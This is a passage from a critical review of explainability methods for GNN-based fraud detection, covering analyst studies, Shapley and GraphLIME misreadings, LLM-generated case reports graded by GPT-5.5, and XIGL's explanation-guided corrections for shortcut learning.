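Analysts worked faster with the score. Real explanations slowed them down without improving their decisions, and fake explanations did about as well as real ones. Analysts caught less fraud when they had explanations, but none of the real explainers differed significantly from the score alone. With roughly 75 fraudulent purchases per condition, a drop from 49% to 39% is only about eight cases.

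Analysts said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and 36% with LIME, which had the highest regret. This suggests explanations can make people more confident without making them more accurate. The extra confidence had little practical effect here, because analysts escalated about as many cases as before. They also gave the fake explanations low ratings, so they could recognise nonsense, but a plausible, unfaithful explanation would be harder to spot.

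Because there were only three analysts, each had to work through all the conditions. The fake explanations came last, when the analysts may already have learned to ignore explanations. A decision about a purchase takes a minute, while a laundering investigation can last for months and involve many other people's accounts.

The researchers did not ask the analysts in either experiment what they thought had caused the fraud. A study of graph explanations could include this question fairly easily. Researchers could give two groups of investigators the same flagged accounts, highlight the shop link for only one group, and ask both groups whether the bank should investigate the shopkeeper and whether closing the shop would have prevented the fraud. A third group could also read Tešić and Hahn's note about correlations.

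### From highlighted links to a written case

Someone has to put the explanation into words before it goes into a case file. *Explainable Fraud Detection with GNNExplainer and Shapley Values*, an undergraduate dissertation, leaves this to the analyst, who sees a GNNExplainer subgraph and two bar charts of Shapley values. A Shapley value averages the effect of including a feature or an edge over many combinations of the others.

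The dissertation explains a few cases from simulated JPMorgan data. In one, a client made several quick payments to accounts in places such as Gabon before a withdrawal. Based on the chart for edges, the dissertation correctly states that the model would be less likely to predict fraud without the edge between the client and the withdrawal.

The dissertation's reading of its feature chart is more problematic. The time since the previous transaction has a negative value, which the dissertation takes to mean that shorter gaps make a fraud prediction more likely. By its own formula, a negative value means that this transaction's gap lowered the model's output compared with a randomly chosen gap. If the output is the fraud score, the gap counted against a fraud prediction. *Explanation Navigator* observed the same mistake. Fraudulent transactions in the data did tend to follow one another quickly,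 so the conclusion matched what the writer already knew.

*Explain First, Trust Later* (Watson, 2025) uses a language model to write the explanations. A GNN flags Bitcoin wallets, and an explainer called GraphLIME assigns weights to their features. The prompt describes these as the features that "influenced the model's decision". This description already overstates what the weights show, because GraphLIME compares the features and predictions of nearby nodes without changing any of them, so its weights are only associations.

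The prompt then contains instructions for the language model to interpret the wallet's behaviour and, if appropriate, name a type of fraud. In the published example, the wallet had received about 5,160 bitcoin and forwarded the same amount. The generated text attributes the flag mainly to a high number of connections and a high median amount received. But the wallet had only five connections, and the sample input includes the median's weight but not its value. The language model may have mistaken high weights for high values, although the prompt contained a warning against this.

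The text adds that the quick turnover "could be indicative of a money laundering scheme". Yet the total amount sent had a weight of zero, so GraphLIME gives no reason to think it contributed to the flag. Innocent people also empty wallets, for example when they move savings to a new one, and the dataset did not label this wallet as either licit or illicit. The text is cautious, though, and recommends further investigation. Watson called the explanations "believable" but did not test whether they were accurate or how readers understood them.

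Soh, Hu and colleagues (2026) evaluated their system, *FRACTION*, much more thoroughly, but it has a different purpose. Given a label, such as "fraudulent", a language model searches the surrounding records for evidence and writes a report. The label need not come from a detector, and the report doesn't describe how one works. The paper's short example supports the label by citing malicious language in one review and similar language in another by the same author, without making a causal claim.

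GPT-5.5 graded the reports from 1 to 5, giving the most weight to "faithfulness", which here means that the records support each statement. FRACTION averaged between 3.7 and 4.2 on three datasets, while the best competing method averaged between 2.6 and 3.0. The comparison somewhat favours FRACTION, because it was trained only on reports that GPT-5.5 had scored 4 or higher. People also rated 20 reports from each of two datasets, and their scores correlated with GPT-5.5's at 0.72 and 0.46.

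A report could score well and still be unfair. A report on M1 might state that the account passed V's money to M2 and that it shops at S, as 39 other mules do. The records support every word, but a reader could easily conclude that the shop was involved. Reports also score higher for agreeing with the label, even if the label is wrong. In the Amazon data, a review counts as risky if it has at least one vote and fewer than half of its votes are "helpful". A well-documented report could therefore accuse an honest but unpopular reviewer of fraud.

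### When an explanation helps to fix the model

An explanation that highlights the shop can also do some good, if the analyst realises that the model should not be relying on it. *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in Graph Neural Networks through Active Explanation Guidance* presents XIGL, a method that uses such corrections. Someone marks which nodes are relevant, and training adds a penalty for sensitivity to the rest:

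penalty = λ × Σ (gradient at each irrelevant node)² / Σ (gradient at each node)²

We can apply the same idea to the links in M2's score. The original formula gave the transfer a weight of 2 and the shop a weight of 3, so marking the shop as irrelevant gives a penalty of λ × 9/13, or 0.69λ. After retraining on data from many cities, the weights were 4 and 1, which reduces the penalty to 0.06λ. The penalty would push the model in the same direction as the retraining did, without data from other cities.

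The paper tested this on graphs whose colours matched the label during training but not in the test. The table shows accuracy on the test graphs.

| GNN | Artificial graphs: without → with corrections | Digits: without → with corrections |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 60% → 71% | 26% → 31% |
| GIN | 53% → 74% | 0.2% → 33% |
| GraphSAGE | 57% → 71% | 32% → 31% |
| GAT | 51% → 74% | 23% → 25% |

Corrections raised average accuracy in seven of the eight comparisons. Results on the artificial graphs varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of around 20 points. Accuracy on the digits remained low.

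These models had corrections for every training graph, which would be too much work for a bank. XIGL can instead select a limited number of graphs to correct. Correcting about 100 of the 700 artificial training graphs produced smaller gains, which depended on the GNN and on how XIGL chose the graphs. One promising rule picks graphs where the explanation concentrates on a few nodes, because shortcuts often produce such explanations.

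The corrections came from an answer key, so the experiments don't show whether analysts could supply them. The paper suggests that people may recognise an obvious shortcut even if they don't know the true cause, which seems right for snack purchases. It also warns that corrections may not help if the explanation is unfaithful. If the model relied on the shop but its explanation showed an account fee, the analyst's correction would target the fee, and the model could keep flagging the shop's customers.
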